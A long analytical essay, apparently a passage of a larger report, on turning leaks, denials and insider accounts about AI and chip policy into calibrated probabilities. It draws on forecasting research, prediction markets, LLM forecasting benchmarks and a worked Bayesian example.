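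On 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only about 20 companies, which the government had approved, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). In a statement quoted by Fortune (2026), OpenAI said it had limited the release at the government's request. It also said that officials supported its plan for a broad release soon if further testing raised no concerns. OpenAI had an interest in making the delay look short, but the assurance held. By 8 July the White House had cleared the models, and OpenAI planned to release them the next day, according to Holmberg's *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* (2026). OpenAI also had good reason to be careful, because its customers would have known within weeks if the assurance was wrong.

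Sacks had reportedly warned Trump that voluntary review would become a licensing system in practice. He was an interested party, but his warning matched what happened in June better than the order's wording did. Those events only partly support him, because Commerce might well have acted against Anthropic even if Trump had never signed the order.

### A framework that outsiders could not read

The order gave agencies 60 days to design the voluntary framework, so the deadline was 1 August. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) quotes an official saying on Monday 3 August that it had been "complete by the deadline", but the White House wouldn't disclose its contents. Anyone forecasting whether the government would finish on time would have had to decide beforehand whether an official's word was enough.

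Anonymous sources were accurate in this case. The Information cited five people who said that the White House had invited companies to review the framework on the Tuesday, and the meeting took place. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) then cited three people who said that the White House did not plan to publish the text. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that it was still unpublished on 10 September. The sources were describing a scheduled meeting and a decision that officials had already made, so their reports would be right as long as officials kept to their plans.

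Companies outside the meeting complained that they couldn't decide whether to join a scheme they hadn't read, according to Semafor's *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026). Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* describes a Wall Street Journal report that officials had also told the federal unit that evaluates AI models to pause its public reports. But in late September, Trump and six AI firms signed a public, voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026).

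### Nvidia's H20 chip

In April 2025 the H20 was the most advanced AI chip that American companies could legally sell to China, and people in the industry expected the government to restrict it. On 9 April, NPR's *Trump administration backs off Nvidia's 'H20' chip crackdown after Mar-a-Lago dinner* (Feng and Allyn, 2025) reported that the White House had put the restrictions on hold. Two sources who weren't authorised to speak said the change came after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, attended a $1 million-a-head dinner at Trump's Florida club. Nvidia had also promised new investment in American data centres. Local stations, including The Public's Radio in Rhode Island, carried the same story, so a reader could have seen it several times without getting any new evidence.

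Nvidia (2025) disclosed in a securities filing that on 9 April, the day of the NPR story, the government had told the company it needed a licence to sell the H20 in China. On 14 April the government said the rule would last indefinitely. The public learned of the requirement on 15 April, and Nvidia expected up to $5.5 billion in charges. A company that misstates facts in a filing risks lawsuits and penalties, so the filing deserves far more trust than an anonymous account.

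NPR's sources may still have been honest. They could have known of a real pause that ended before the story ran, or mistaken a delay for a decision. They also said that the controls had been in preparation for months and that officials had been ready to impose them that week, and this older information was the better guide. A forecaster who gave 80 percent to new restrictions in April and cut that to 20 percent after reading the story would have worsened their Brier score from 0.04 to 0.64.

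Finance Magnates' *How Jensen Huang Got Trump to Greenlight AI Chips for China*, which relies on a New York Times report, describes how Huang kept lobbying through intermediaries and former Trump officials. On 14 July Nvidia announced that the US government had assured it that licences to sell AI chips to China would be granted. Officials began issuing them in August, but Trump also wanted 15 percent of the revenue. The Chinese government, which had promised nothing, discouraged its companies from buying the chips, and Nvidia sold very few. The assurance was therefore accurate about licences but would have misled an investor who used it to forecast sales.

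The NPR story was therefore wrong about April but right that Trump was open to Huang's request. A prediction that he would relent would have failed if it specified April, but it would look good in hindsight if it gave no date.

### A denial in Brussels

The EU AI Act takes effect in stages. In early July 2025, more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the AI developer Mistral, asked the European Commission to pause parts of it for two years. On 4 July, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier ruled this out, saying, "There is no pause." The Commission had a strong reason to be firm, because companies that expected a delay would stop preparing.

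The denial proved accurate for the next deadline, when rules for general-purpose AI models applied from 2 August 2025 as planned. But on 19 November the Commission proposed delaying the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, from August 2026 to as late as December 2027. The proposal needed approval from the European Parliament and the member states, so a forecasting question about whether the Commission would propose a delay could resolve months before one about whether the law would change.

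Regnier wasn't necessarily lying, since the Commission may have changed its mind. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, had said in June that she would not rule out postponing parts of the Act if the technical standards weren't ready. Her remark was more useful to forecasters than the flat denial that followed, because it gave them a condition to watch. The Commission would probably have denied a pause in July whether or not it was considering one, so the denial's likelihood ratio is close to 1. Finance ministers similarly deny that they are considering a devaluation, because admitting it could cause a run on the currency.

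### The order on state AI laws

In November 2025 a draft order leaked that would have the Justice Department challenge state AI laws in court and withhold some federal broadband money from states with laws the administration disliked. Press reports said that Trump might sign it by 21 November, but Reuters reported that day that the White House had put it on hold. Officials treated talk of the order as speculation until an announcement, but did not call the draft fake.

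Trump signed an order on 11 December that created a Justice Department task force to litigate over AI, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, a law firm's note on a later order. The signed version kept the threat to broadband money and asked Congress for a national law that would leave some state rules alone, including those on child safety. The leaked text again predicted the main provisions, but the reported date was again wrong, by about three weeks.

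### What Bessent said about Trump and Xi

After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November 2026, Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement from the talks included this (Voice of America, 2026, *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*). Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" without giving details. In China's account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", which is close to Bessent's version but doesn't mention the military.

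Bessent had led much of the administration's response to Mythos, and his government would benefit from a diplomatic success, but that alone doesn't make his account doubtful. The missing text is a better reason for caution, because the White House could have put the agreement in its own readout without China's permission, as it did in November 2024 when Joe Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. The leaders probably discussed human control of AI, but "agreed" may be Bessent's summary of a friendlier and vaguer exchange. Forecasters can't score his account until somebody asks a question with a deadline, such as whether the two governments will publish a joint text on military AI by the end of 2027.

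### Do texts beat intentions?

The two leaked drafts predicted the contents of the signed orders well, but reports of what officials intended to do, and when, often failed. The dates were wrong in both cases, and the H20 story was wrong within hours. Denials didn't hold for long. The Commission's denial lasted four and a half months, and Wiles rebuked Hassett's licensing idea only weeks before the Commerce Department required a licence from Anthropic.

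There are exceptions. Unnamed people correctly reported the August meeting and the plan to keep the framework secret. The assurances to OpenAI and Nvidia came true in the narrow sense. The text of the June order was public and final, but it would have misled anyone who used it to predict whether the government would restrict a model that month.

Five cases chosen because they were interesting can't show how often leaked drafts become policy. Leaked drafts that are later dropped attract little attention, so a list of well-known cases will leave most of them out. To estimate the rate, somebody would have to collect every leaked draft order over several years, including the forgotten ones, and count how many became policy within a fixed period.

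Timing could also explain part of the pattern. Agencies have usually resolved most of their disagreements by the time a full draft circulates, and most of the AI Action Plan was settled months before publication, whereas a spoken remark can come at any stage. Late leaks may predict decisions better than early ones, and having the text may matter much less than it seems. These five cases can't separate the effect of timing from the effect of having the text.

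### Leaks that are meant to change the outcome

A leak can affect the policy it describes. Officials sometimes reveal a proposal to find out who objects, which is known as a trial balloon. Opponents may leak a draft to give others time to stop it, and supporters may leak one to make a retreat look weak. Any of these leaks can be accurate when the reporter receives it and wrong by the time officials decide.

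This makes the leaker's side important, though in a less obvious way than one might expect. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a forecaster thinks a president is 50 percent likely to sign an order this month. Opponents rarely bother to leak a draft that is going nowhere, so a leak from an opponent suggests that the signing is close, and this alone might justify 70 percent. But suppose the publicity allows opponents to stop 40 percent of the orders that presidents would otherwise have signed:

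$$0.70\times(1-0.40)=0.42$$

After learning that the draft is real and nearly ready, the forecaster should lower the estimate to 42 percent. A supporter might instead leak because the order has stalled, which suggests a lower chance, perhaps 35 percent. If the publicity saves a fifth of the orders that would have failed, the estimate becomes 0.35 + 0.65 × 0.2, or 48 percent. The forecaster seldom knows which kind of leaker was responsible, and should then stay near 50 percent and focus on predicting what the order will contain.

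It is unclear whether leaks did any of this in May 2026. The White House had given industry officials details of the order on the Tuesday night, and Sacks had attended the briefings, so the people who objected could have learned about it without a leak. The full draft appeared after the order was cancelled, and whoever leaked it may have wanted to show how mild it was. Gizmodo's reporter was puzzled that Trump had turned against a voluntary programme, the reaction a disappointed supporter of the order would have hoped for.

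The H20 story would have been useful to an official who wanted the restrictions, because it made the White House look as if it had given up a security policy in exchange for a dinner. But the government told Nvidia about the licence requirement on the same day, so the story had little time to change anyone's mind. Outsiders cannot easily tell a false leak from a true one that led officials to change their plans. A forecaster who scores a reporter's sources by whether the leaked policies happened will therefore mark some of them down for stories that were accurate when published. That is still the right way to score them for estimating whether a policy will happen, because leaks that regularly stop the policies they describe are a bad reason to expect those policies.

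## Do people with inside access forecast policy better than outsiders?

A few leaks about AI orders and chip rules can't show whether inside access generally makes people better forecasters, but researchers have tested this on thousands of scored forecasts, mostly about foreign affairs. Access seems to help less than people expect, and it often matters less than whether the forecaster starts from a base rate and how a group combines its members' estimates.

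### Experts and volunteers

In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock scored more than 80,000 forecasts that he had collected between 1984 and 2003 from 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living. A typical question had three possible answers, such as increase, decrease or stay about the same. On average, the experts did worse than they would have by giving each answer a one-in-three chance. Events they had called impossible happened about 15 percent of the time.

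Tetlock also found that doctorates, years of experience, policy jobs and access to classified information made almost no difference to accuracy. People forecasting outside their own specialty did about as well as specialists. Those who drew on many ideas and doubted all of them beat those who explained everything with one big theory. The experts whom journalists consulted most tended to be less accurate. Simple statistical rules beat all of these forecasters. *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014) reports that even the best human forecasters accounted for only about 20 percent of the variation in outcomes.

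His result on classified access is weaker than it sounds. A forecaster who had once held a security clearance had probably not seen a secret document about the question he was forecasting. The forecasts were also anonymous, so experts lost nothing by being careless.

Tetlock and Barbara Mellers went on to lead the Good Judgment Project, one of five teams in a tournament that IARPA, the research arm of the US intelligence agencies, ran from 2011 to 2015. Thousands of volunteers made over a million forecasts on about 500 questions, such as who would become president of Russia in 2012. *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis* (Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz, 2022) describes how the project trained people to use base rates and resist common biases, put some of them in teams, and gave more weight to forecasters with good records. According to AI Impacts' *Evidence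 on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, the project beat the official control group by 60 percent in its first year and 78 percent in its second, and its teams were 23 percent more accurate than individuals.

The project called its top 2 percent of forecasters "superforecasters". Harvard Kennedy School (2026), reporting on a June panel with Tetlock, attributed their success to habits of mind rather than insider knowledge. Superforecasters think in probabilities, revise them as news arrives, and commit to a number.

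### Forecasters with secret information

The best-known claim that outsiders forecast better than intelligence analysts comes from an insider. In November 2013 the Washington Post columnist David Ignatius cited "a participant in the project" for the finding that the Good Judgment Project's top forecasters did about 30 percent better than the average intelligence analyst with access to intercepts. Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler, who work for Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the project and sells forecasts, don't know what Ignatius saw. When he wrote, fewer than a fifth of the questions in the main published comparison had closed. They also concede, against their company's commercial interest, that its website had described the result imprecisely.

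Seth Goldstein, who managed the programme at IARPA, led that comparison. From 2010 the agencies ran a prediction market on their classified network, where about 4,300 people eventually made some 190,000 forecasts. They used points instead of money to trade shares that paid out if an event happened, and the price served as the group's probability. Goldstein and his colleagues compared this market with the project's volunteers on 139 questions from 2013 and 2014. The project's best method was 34.7 percent more accurate than the market.

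Much of that lead may have come from the way the forecasts were combined. The method averaged the latest forecasts from a selection of volunteers, gave more weight to those with better records, and then moved the average closer to 0 or 100 percent. To see why the last step helps, suppose two people start at 50 percent and each finds an independent piece of evidence with a likelihood ratio of 3. Each forecasts 75 percent, so their average is also 75 percent, but the two pieces of evidence together justify odds of 9 to 1, or 90 percent.

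The lead disappeared when both groups used prediction markets. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (technicalities, Misha_Yagudin and Arb, 2022), a review published by the consultancy Arb Research, found that the volunteers' market did about as well as the analysts' market, while a plain average of the volunteers' forecasts did notably worse. Either the analysts' secret information added little on these questions, or it helped and the volunteers made up for it with skill.

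Two features of the contest may have hidden the value of secret information. Volunteers had to be able to research every question using public sources, but secret information may matter most on subjects that outsiders don't know to ask about. Analysts could also choose which questions to forecast, and a reader of the review suggested that some may have forecast outside their expertise, such as an expert on the Horn of Africa guessing the price of the rouble.

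Stastny and Lehner (2018), in *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports*, tested the agencies' finished work instead. They took 99 forecasts from 41 classified reports, each the agreed view of several agencies, and turned them into questions for the market. The reports used phrases such as "moderate confidence", so five experienced analysts read them and estimated the probabilities they implied. Their estimates were off by an average of 41.6 points, and the market's by 30.2.

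The market had fresher news, because the questions were posted weeks or months after the reports came out. But if that explained its lead, the lead would have been larger on the questions with the longest delays, and it was smaller.

Mandel (2019), in *Too soon to tell*, objected that the readers' estimates of what a report implied followed their own opinions, with a correlation of 0.52. Those opinions were about as accurate as the market, with Brier scores of 0.194 and 0.188 respectively. After the readers had studied the reports, their own forecasts improved to 0.150. This is the closest these studies come to testing how much a secret document helps one person forecast, and it suggests an improvement of about a fifth. But by then the readers had also thought about each question several times and considered the latest news. Of their individual forecasts, 113 got better and 91 got worse,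 a difference that could be due to chance.

In 37 cases, a reader moved their forecast away from the report's, and in 32 of these the reader became more accurate. One reader started at 60 percent, took the report to imply 75 percent, and dropped to 25 percent. The facts in the report were evidently useful even where its conclusion was wrong. A podcast guest's good description of a meeting could likewise be useful even if the guest's prediction is wrong.

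### The Canadian analysts

Canadian analysts have a much better record. Mandel and Barnes collected 1,514 forecasts, each with a numerical probability, that 15 analysts in the government's Middle East and Africa division made between 2005 and 2011. The analysts were on the right side of 50 percent for 94 percent of them, and their Brier score was 0.074. Always forecasting the base rate would have produced a worse score of 0.240. If anything, the analysts were too cautious, especially on hard questions and on those that mattered most to policymakers.

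Mandel and Barnes left out about a fifth of the numerical forecasts because nobody could say clearly whether the event had happened. Counting these as partly right or wrong raised the score only to 0.090. A bigger problem is that the analysts chose what to forecast, and some of their forecasts were fairly safe, such as a 10 percent chance that either of two countries would decide to launch an offensive war within six months. No outsiders answered the same questions, so nobody knows how much of the accuracy came from secret information.

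Some of the analysts' accuracy probably came from having to put a number on each forecast, defend it to a manager and consult colleagues. A former official on a podcast may have had similar access, but does none of this.

Insiders also seldom leave a record of forecasts that anyone can check. Samotin and her colleagues interviewed 25 national security professionals about why American agencies had largely ignored their own prediction market, which closed when its funding ended in 2020. One interviewee estimated that only 10 to 20 finished reports had cited the market. Sixty percent pointed to bureaucratic politics, including analysts' fear of looking wrong, and 56 percent to a lack of interest in numerical probabilities. Tetlock told the Harvard panel that prominent experts gain little by giving numbers, because "the best they can do is tie".

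In experiments by Mark Travers, Leaf Van Boven and Charles Judd, people judged the same foreign policy information to be of higher quality when they believed it had been secret. The researchers called this the secrecy heuristic. Listeners will therefore tend to give too much credit to a guest who says "I can't tell you how I know this."

### Former clerks and a simple model

The US Supreme Court is almost as closed as a White House meeting, since the justices deliberate with no one else present. Martin, Quinn and colleagues asked legal experts to predict, before the arguments in each case of the 2002 term, whether the Court would affirm or reverse the lower court's decision (*Competing Approaches to Predicting Supreme Court Decision Making*, 2004). Of the 83 experts, 38 had worked inside the Court as clerks to a justice.

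They competed against a statistical model built from 628 earlier decisions by the same nine justices. It used six simple facts about a case, including which court it came from, who was appealing, and whether the lower court's ruling was liberal or conservative. For Justice Sandra Day O'Connor, often the deciding vote, the model first checked whether the lower court's ruling was liberal. If it was, the model predicted that she would vote to reverse.

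The model correctly predicted the outcomes of 75 percent of 68 Supreme Court cases, and the experts 59 percent. The experts were slightly better at predicting individual justices' votes, at 67.9 percent against 66.7 percent, but they were least accurate on O'Connor's. Their knowledge helped in narrow procedural cases. In one, all three experts correctly predicted a unanimous decision to affirm, while the model predicted a 5–4 reversal.

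An even simpler rule, always answering "reverse", would also have beaten the experts. The Arb Research review puts the Court's historical reversal rate at about 70 percent, so that rule would normally be right about 70 percent of the time. One term is a small sample, and the former clerks' inside knowledge was probably years old. Still, the experts seem to have given too much weight to the details of each case and too little to the Court's habits.

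### How rarely policy changes

The intelligence reports in Stastny and Lehner's study had the same weakness. About 18 of the 99 events happened. Of the 24 events given roughly a 70 percent chance in the reports, 8 happened, and of the 22 given roughly a 50 percent chance, 2 did.

A rough calculation from those groups, taking each forecast as the middle of its range, gives the reports a Brier score of about 0.22 and the market about 0.14. (Mandel's figures are higher because he counted a question once for each reader.) A person who had read nothing and answered 18 percent every time would have scored:

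$$0.18\times(1-0.18)^2+0.82\times 0.18^2\approx 0.15$$

Nobody could have known the 18 percent in advance, but any fixed answer between 10 and 25 percent would have scored almost as well. An outsider who gave the same sensible base rate for every question would therefore have beaten the agencies' joint reports and nearly matched their market.

Base rates for policy are low too. Members of Congress introduced roughly 16,000 bills in 2023 and 2024, and under 2 percent (274) became law. The ideas in those bills become law more often than this rate suggests, because Congress often folds a bill into a larger one. A bill that has already passed one chamber also has far better odds than a new one.

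Frank Baumgartner and four colleagues studied outcomes closer to those insiders talk about. For *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), they randomly chose 98 issues that lobbyists were working on in Washington, interviewed more than 300 people involved, and followed each issue for four years. Policy had not changed on about 70 percent of the issues after two years, or on about 60 percent after four. When it did change, it usually changed a lot.

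Those figures imply that policy has roughly a 12 to 16 percent chance of changing each year. People were already lobbying on every one of these issues, so a true account of intense activity behind the scenes, which is normal even when policy will probably stay the same, is no reason to forecast a higher chance.

AI policy in 2026 may move faster than the issues Baumgartner studied, most of which needed Congress, because the president can issue executive orders without it and the technology keeps requiring new decisions. But nobody seems to have counted how often a White House proposal on technology becomes an order within a year, so a forecaster has to guess how far to raise the figure.

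### Forecasting what one wants

Most insiders are also partisans, and partisans tend to predict what they want. Donald Granberg and Edward Brent studied surveys from American presidential elections between 1952 and 1980 and found that about four voters expected their own candidate to win for every one who expected a loss. Those voters all had much the same public information.

Private knowledge doesn't prevent poor forecasts. Jane Goodman-Delahunty and colleagues asked 481 American lawyers to state their minimum goal for a coming case and estimate their chance of achieving it. The result fell short of that goal in 44 percent of the cases, even though the lawyers had read the files and met the witnesses. More experienced lawyers were no better at judging their chances.

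In an experiment by Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and colleagues, pairs of students played the two sides of a lawsuit over a road accident, read the same case materials, and guessed what the judge had awarded. Their guesses were about $18,600 apart if they knew their side before reading, but only about $6,900 apart if they learned it afterwards. The bias seems to have affected how students took in the evidence, so asking them later to be objective would not have been enough.

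A lobbyist has taken a side before the meeting starts, so he may be sincere but biased when he reports that the minister was "clearly on board." Some advocates instead have an incentive to predict the outcome they fear, because alarm brings in donations.

### The few scored forecasts about AI policy

The most useful test so far is *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety federal statute or executive order*, a question on Metaculus, a forecasting site where volunteers post probabilities. It had 820 forecasters by July 2026. The question resolves yes if a law or executive order made during 2026 puts at least one new AI safety requirement on a private company that develops or deploys AI models. Mandatory risk assessments, incident reports and access controls would count, according to *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety federal statute*, a version on the play-money prediction site Manifold that resolves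 the same way.

Manifold's price was 26 percent on 9 May, before the leaks about Trump's order. Metaculus was at 23 percent on 11 June, nine days after he signed it, and at 21 percent on 26 July, after the Commerce Department had imposed and lifted its licence requirement on Anthropic. These figures come from two sites and don't form a single series, but neither the order nor the licence requirement seems to have moved forecasters much.

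They had good reason not to change their forecasts. The order's review scheme was voluntary, and the Metaculus page listed "Watered down EO reduces likelihood" as a factor. The licence requirement was binding, but it rested on existing export law, not a new statute or executive order. A forecaster who had known in April that both were coming would still probably have had to answer no.

The forecast may also have been steady partly because few entrants were updating it. The question belongs to a yearly contest run with the blog Astral Codex Ten, and many entrants probably answered in January and never returned to it. The number of forecasters rose by only one between 11 June and 26 July. The deadline is 31 December 2026. The July forecast will get a Brier score of 0.04 if nothing more happens, and 0.62 if Trump signs a binding order in the last weeks of the year.

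A question worded differently could resolve yes on the same event. Octagon AI's *Will Trump order pre-release federal review of AI models?* describes a contract on the betting exchange Kalshi that pays out if Trump directs a federal process for reviewing AI models before their release. The June order looks much closer to meeting that condition. An insider's claim in May that "Trump is going to act on frontier AI" would have helped people trading the Kalshi contract but misled people answering the Metaculus question.

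Few other AI policy forecasts have been scored. On Metaculus, only 31 forecasters put the chance that Biden's AI order would be revoked or amended before November 2028 at 89 percent (*Will the Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development*, 2024). Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, giving the forecast a Brier score of about 0.01. This was a fairly easy call because the Republican platform had promised to repeal the order.

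Metaculus' *Will the community prediction be higher than 35.00% on 2025-08-29* (2025) scored people on whether other forecasters would become more confident that the government would mandate AI safety checks by January 2029, and those forecasters did not. This tests how well forecasters predict one another, and the deadline for the question about the checks themselves is still years away.

The RAND Forecasting Initiative asked whether Congress would pass a law regulating AI systems or their development before 2026, and explained that the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which bans publishing non-consensual AI-generated intimate images, does not directly regulate AI systems. Good Judgment Open's *Before 10 October 2026, will a California state or US federal court* (2025) asked about court orders against California's law on frontier AI. Such questions are individually useful, but nobody appears to have published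 scores for a large set of them or compared officials' forecasts with outsiders' on the same questions.

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) doesn't yet show whether insiders forecast policy better than outsiders. It surveyed 339 experts from industry, universities and policy organisations about AI's progress and effects, such as its share of American electricity use. Policy specialists gave much the same answers as computer scientists and economists, and the experts as a whole mostly agreed with superforecasters. Many of the forecasts run to 2030 or 2040, so nobody can score them yet, and they mainly concern the technology and its use rather than government policy.

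### Betting on private information

An insider can also reveal what he knows by betting on it. On real-money prediction markets a winning share pays a dollar, so anyone who knows that an event will happen can profit by buying shares for less than that, which pushes up the price.

Around the start of January 2026, an account on the betting site Polymarket bet just over $30,000 that Nicolás Maduro would lose power in Venezuela, and won more than $400,000 when American forces captured him. In April, federal prosecutors charged a US soldier with placing the bets and said he had used classified information from his part in the operation. Israeli prosecutors had charged a reservist and a civilian in February with using military secrets to bet on the same site. Also in February, Wired reported that OpenAI had dismissed an employee for trading on confidential information.

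Some inside information reached the markets in these cases, but prices may reflect little of it. The Maduro account got back about 13 dollars for every dollar it staked, so it paid an average of roughly 7 or 8 cents a share. Days or hours before Maduro fell, other traders were still selling at prices that implied his fall was very unlikely. The purchases were a better clue than the price, but few outsiders looked at them until after the raid.

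A bet is harder to fake than a remark because the bettor can lose money. A trader who buys a prediction-market share at 30 cents loses the 30 cents if the order never comes, while a podcast guest who calls the order 80 percent likely loses nothing. If the guest believed his forecast, he would expect to make 50 cents on each share he bought at that price. His failure to buy is only weak evidence that he doesn't believe it, though, since his employer or the law may forbid him to trade.

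Listeners know who is telling them a story, but they can't tell from a market price whether the buyer is an official with a draft order, a partisan trying to make his side look strong, or someone who has just heard the same podcast. David Rothschild and Rajiv Sethi studied trading on the prediction market Intrade in the last two weeks of the 2012 presidential election and found that one trader lost about $4 million backing Mitt Romney. He may have been trying to move the price, or he may simply have believed Romney would win. Either way, the price partly reflected one man's bets and not only the opinion of a crowd.

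The same caution applies even more to small markets. In May 2026 Manifold's version of the AI safety question had 34 traders, all using play money. In January a copy of the question on Manifold had a price of 37 percent, but with only three traders that price was weak evidence. Arb Research concluded that well-combined individual forecasts generally beat prediction markets when few people trade, as is the case in nearly every market on AI policy.

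### AI systems as outsiders

AI forecasting systems are outsiders, since they usually work from published news. Lu (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters*, gave 12 models 464 Metaculus questions from the second half of 2024, with up to 30 summarised news articles for each. The best model, OpenAI's o3, had a Brier score of 0.135 overall and 0.120 on politics and government, though it did worse than a group of expert human forecasters. Many of the political questions were about things like candidates' poll ratings, which depend little on what anyone says in private.

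Lu also had the models write a scene in which two famous forecasters discussed the question, instead of asking for a probability directly. o3's score worsened from 0.135 to 0.199. The models had the same articles in both cases, so the storytelling seems to have made the forecasts worse.

Those models are now old. By October 2025 the best AI system on ForecastBench, which compares human and AI forecasters over time, scored 0.101 against 0.081 for superforecasters (lower is better). A straight-line extension of the trend had AI catching up in November 2026, with a plausible range from December 2025 to January 2028. Metaculus's teams of top human forecasters beat teams of the best AI systems in all four quarterly contests between mid-2024 and mid-2025. In its Spring 2026 Cup, a system using Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 came 33rd of 1,130 entrants, but it also came 33rd among the 54 who had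 answered most of the questions. Models have improved a lot since then, and in June 2026 Tetlock told the Harvard panel that AI might soon be "very close to, or beyond, the best humans".

If that is right, a forecaster will soon be able to get a good outsider's estimate of most political questions for a few dollars, and an insider's account will be useful only for what it adds to that estimate. But these systems depend heavily on the news they retrieve. In one live test, removing a system's search access made its Brier score 3.6 times worse. Thirty articles about a planned executive order may all rest on one anonymous aide, and it is unclear how often AI forecasts account for this.

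## How can a forecaster turn an insider account into a probability?

A forecaster who already has an outsider's estimate, from a base rate or an AI system, has to decide how much an insider's account should change it. Splitting that decision into smaller parts makes each part easier to debate.

1. Write down the exact claim (who said what to whom, and when), and write the dated forecast question separately.
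2. Estimate how likely the claim and the outcome were before anyone told the story.
3. List the speaker's access to the meeting, interest in the story and record on this subject.
4. Trace how each report reached the public, and merge reports that go back to one person.
5. Estimate how often this speaker would tell the story if it were true and if it were false, with a range for the second figure.
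6. Estimate the chance of the outcome if the claim is true and if it is false, and combine the two.
7. Record the numbers and the reasons, and score both the forecast and the source after the deadline.

### A promise and an order

Suppose that in early January a lobbyist for data-centre companies says on a podcast that the president promised him an executive order to speed up building permits. The forecast question is whether the president will sign such an order by 31 March. The forecaster would have much less to work with if the lobbyist had said only that the White House was "fully behind us", because that doesn't report a promise.

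Before the podcast, the forecaster thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the president made such a promise. If he did, the chance that he signs in time is 35 percent. If he didn't, it is 8 percent, since he might sign for other reasons. The forecast before the podcast is therefore:

$$0.10\times 0.35+0.90\times 0.08=0.107$$

That 11 percent should match the probability the forecaster would give the order without considering promises. If similar past orders suggest 25 percent, at least one of the three inputs is probably wrong, and the forecaster should find out which before taking the podcast into account.

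The lobbyist's account has a likelihood ratio of 3, as in the earlier example, so it raises the probability of a promise from 10 to 25 percent. The same account from a clerk with nothing to gain would raise it to 77 percent. The table shows how each account changes the forecast. The middle row assumes that the president keeps such promises 35 percent of the time, as above, and the other rows assume lower or higher rates.

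| Chance of an order if he promised one | Before any account | After the lobbyist | After the clerk | Promise certain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 9% | 11% | 17% | 20% |
| 35% | 11% | 15% | 29% | 35% |
| 70% | 14% | 24% | 56% | 70% |

In the middle row, the lobbyist's story adds only four points, and even a recording of the promise would leave the order less likely than not. Investigating the lobbyist's honesty could put the forecast anywhere between 8 and 35 percent, but the clerk's column runs from 17 to 56 percent depending only on how reliably this president keeps his private promises. Outsiders can often research his reliability by listing his earlier promises to industry groups and counting how many he kept on time. In May 2026, Trump cancelled a signing ceremony after the White House had invited guests, which is a stronger commitment than most promises.

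The 8 percent chance of an order without a promise deserves as much care as the 35 percent chance of an order with one. If it were 3 percent, the forecast after the lobbyist's account would be 11 percent, and if it were 15 percent, the forecast would be 20 percent.

The rate at which the lobbyist would tell a false story is also a guess. If it is between 10 and 40 percent, the forecast is between 19 percent (at the lowest rate) and 12 percent (at the highest). To get a single number, the forecaster should average the possible rates and then do the calculation once. Rates of 10, 20 and 40 percent, if equally likely, average 23 percent and give a forecast of 14 percent.

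This assumes that the podcast doesn't change the outcome, as some leaks do. If it alerts opponents of the order, the 35 percent should be lower. If lobbyists go public mainly when an order has stalled, both the 35 and the 8 should be lower.

### How political scientists weigh interviews

Scholars who study a single political decision have a similar problem, because much of their evidence is what politicians tell them afterwards. *Explicit Bayesian Analysis for Process Tracing* (Fairfield and Charman, 2017) applies Bayes' rule to this problem. Process tracing means explaining one event by checking rival explanations against detailed evidence.

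Their main advice on testimony is to treat "source S stated X" as the evidence, rather than X itself. For each explanation, the scholar then imagines a world where it is true and asks how surprising it would be for this person to say X in that world. They reject giving a source a single accuracy score, because a person's reasons for lying depend on what actually happened.

One example is a 2005 Chilean tax reform, in which the right-wing opposition voted to abolish a tax break for wealthy shareholders that it had defended for years. Fairfield argues that President Ricardo Lagos shamed it into doing so. The opposition's presidential candidate had been complaining about inequality, and Lagos publicly challenged him to help abolish the tax break. Rival explanations were that Chile's stable party system encourages compromise, that politicians follow the typical voter, and that the opposition's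 rich supporters no longer had much to lose.

Lagos and a finance ministry official both told Fairfield that the challenge had worked. Because this claim flattered them, Fairfield and Charman judged that the two men would make it 60 percent of the time if it were true and 6 percent of the time if a rival explanation were true, a ratio of 10. They counted the two statements as one piece of evidence because the men had surely discussed the matter. An opposition deputy said that his side had accepted something it disliked to protect its candidate. Fairfield and Charman thought he would make this embarrassing admission only 5 percent of the time even if it were true, but only 0.005 percent of the time if the party system were the real reason, a ratio of 1,000. Another deputy gave the party line, that the party supported the proposal because the candidate agreed with it. Fairfield and Charman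 would have expected that statement about half the time under any of the explanations, so it didn't favor one over another.

They also warn against comparing a claim with its bare denial. If the police find a suspect's glove at a murder scene, its value as evidence depends on whether the other possible killer is a stranger or a bitter ex-spouse who could have planted it. Similarly, "the president made no promise" could mean that he said something friendly but noncommittal, or that the subject never came up. Suppose each was 45 percent likely at the start, and that the lobbyist would claim a promise 35 percent of the time after a friendly remark and 5 percent of the time after no remark. The average chance of a false claim is still 20 percent, so the chance of a real promise is still 25 percent. But there is now a 66 percent chance that the lobbyist inflated a friendly remark, which makes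 that the most likely explanation. If the chance of an order is 12 percent after a friendly remark and 4 percent after no remark, the forecast becomes 17 percent instead of 15.

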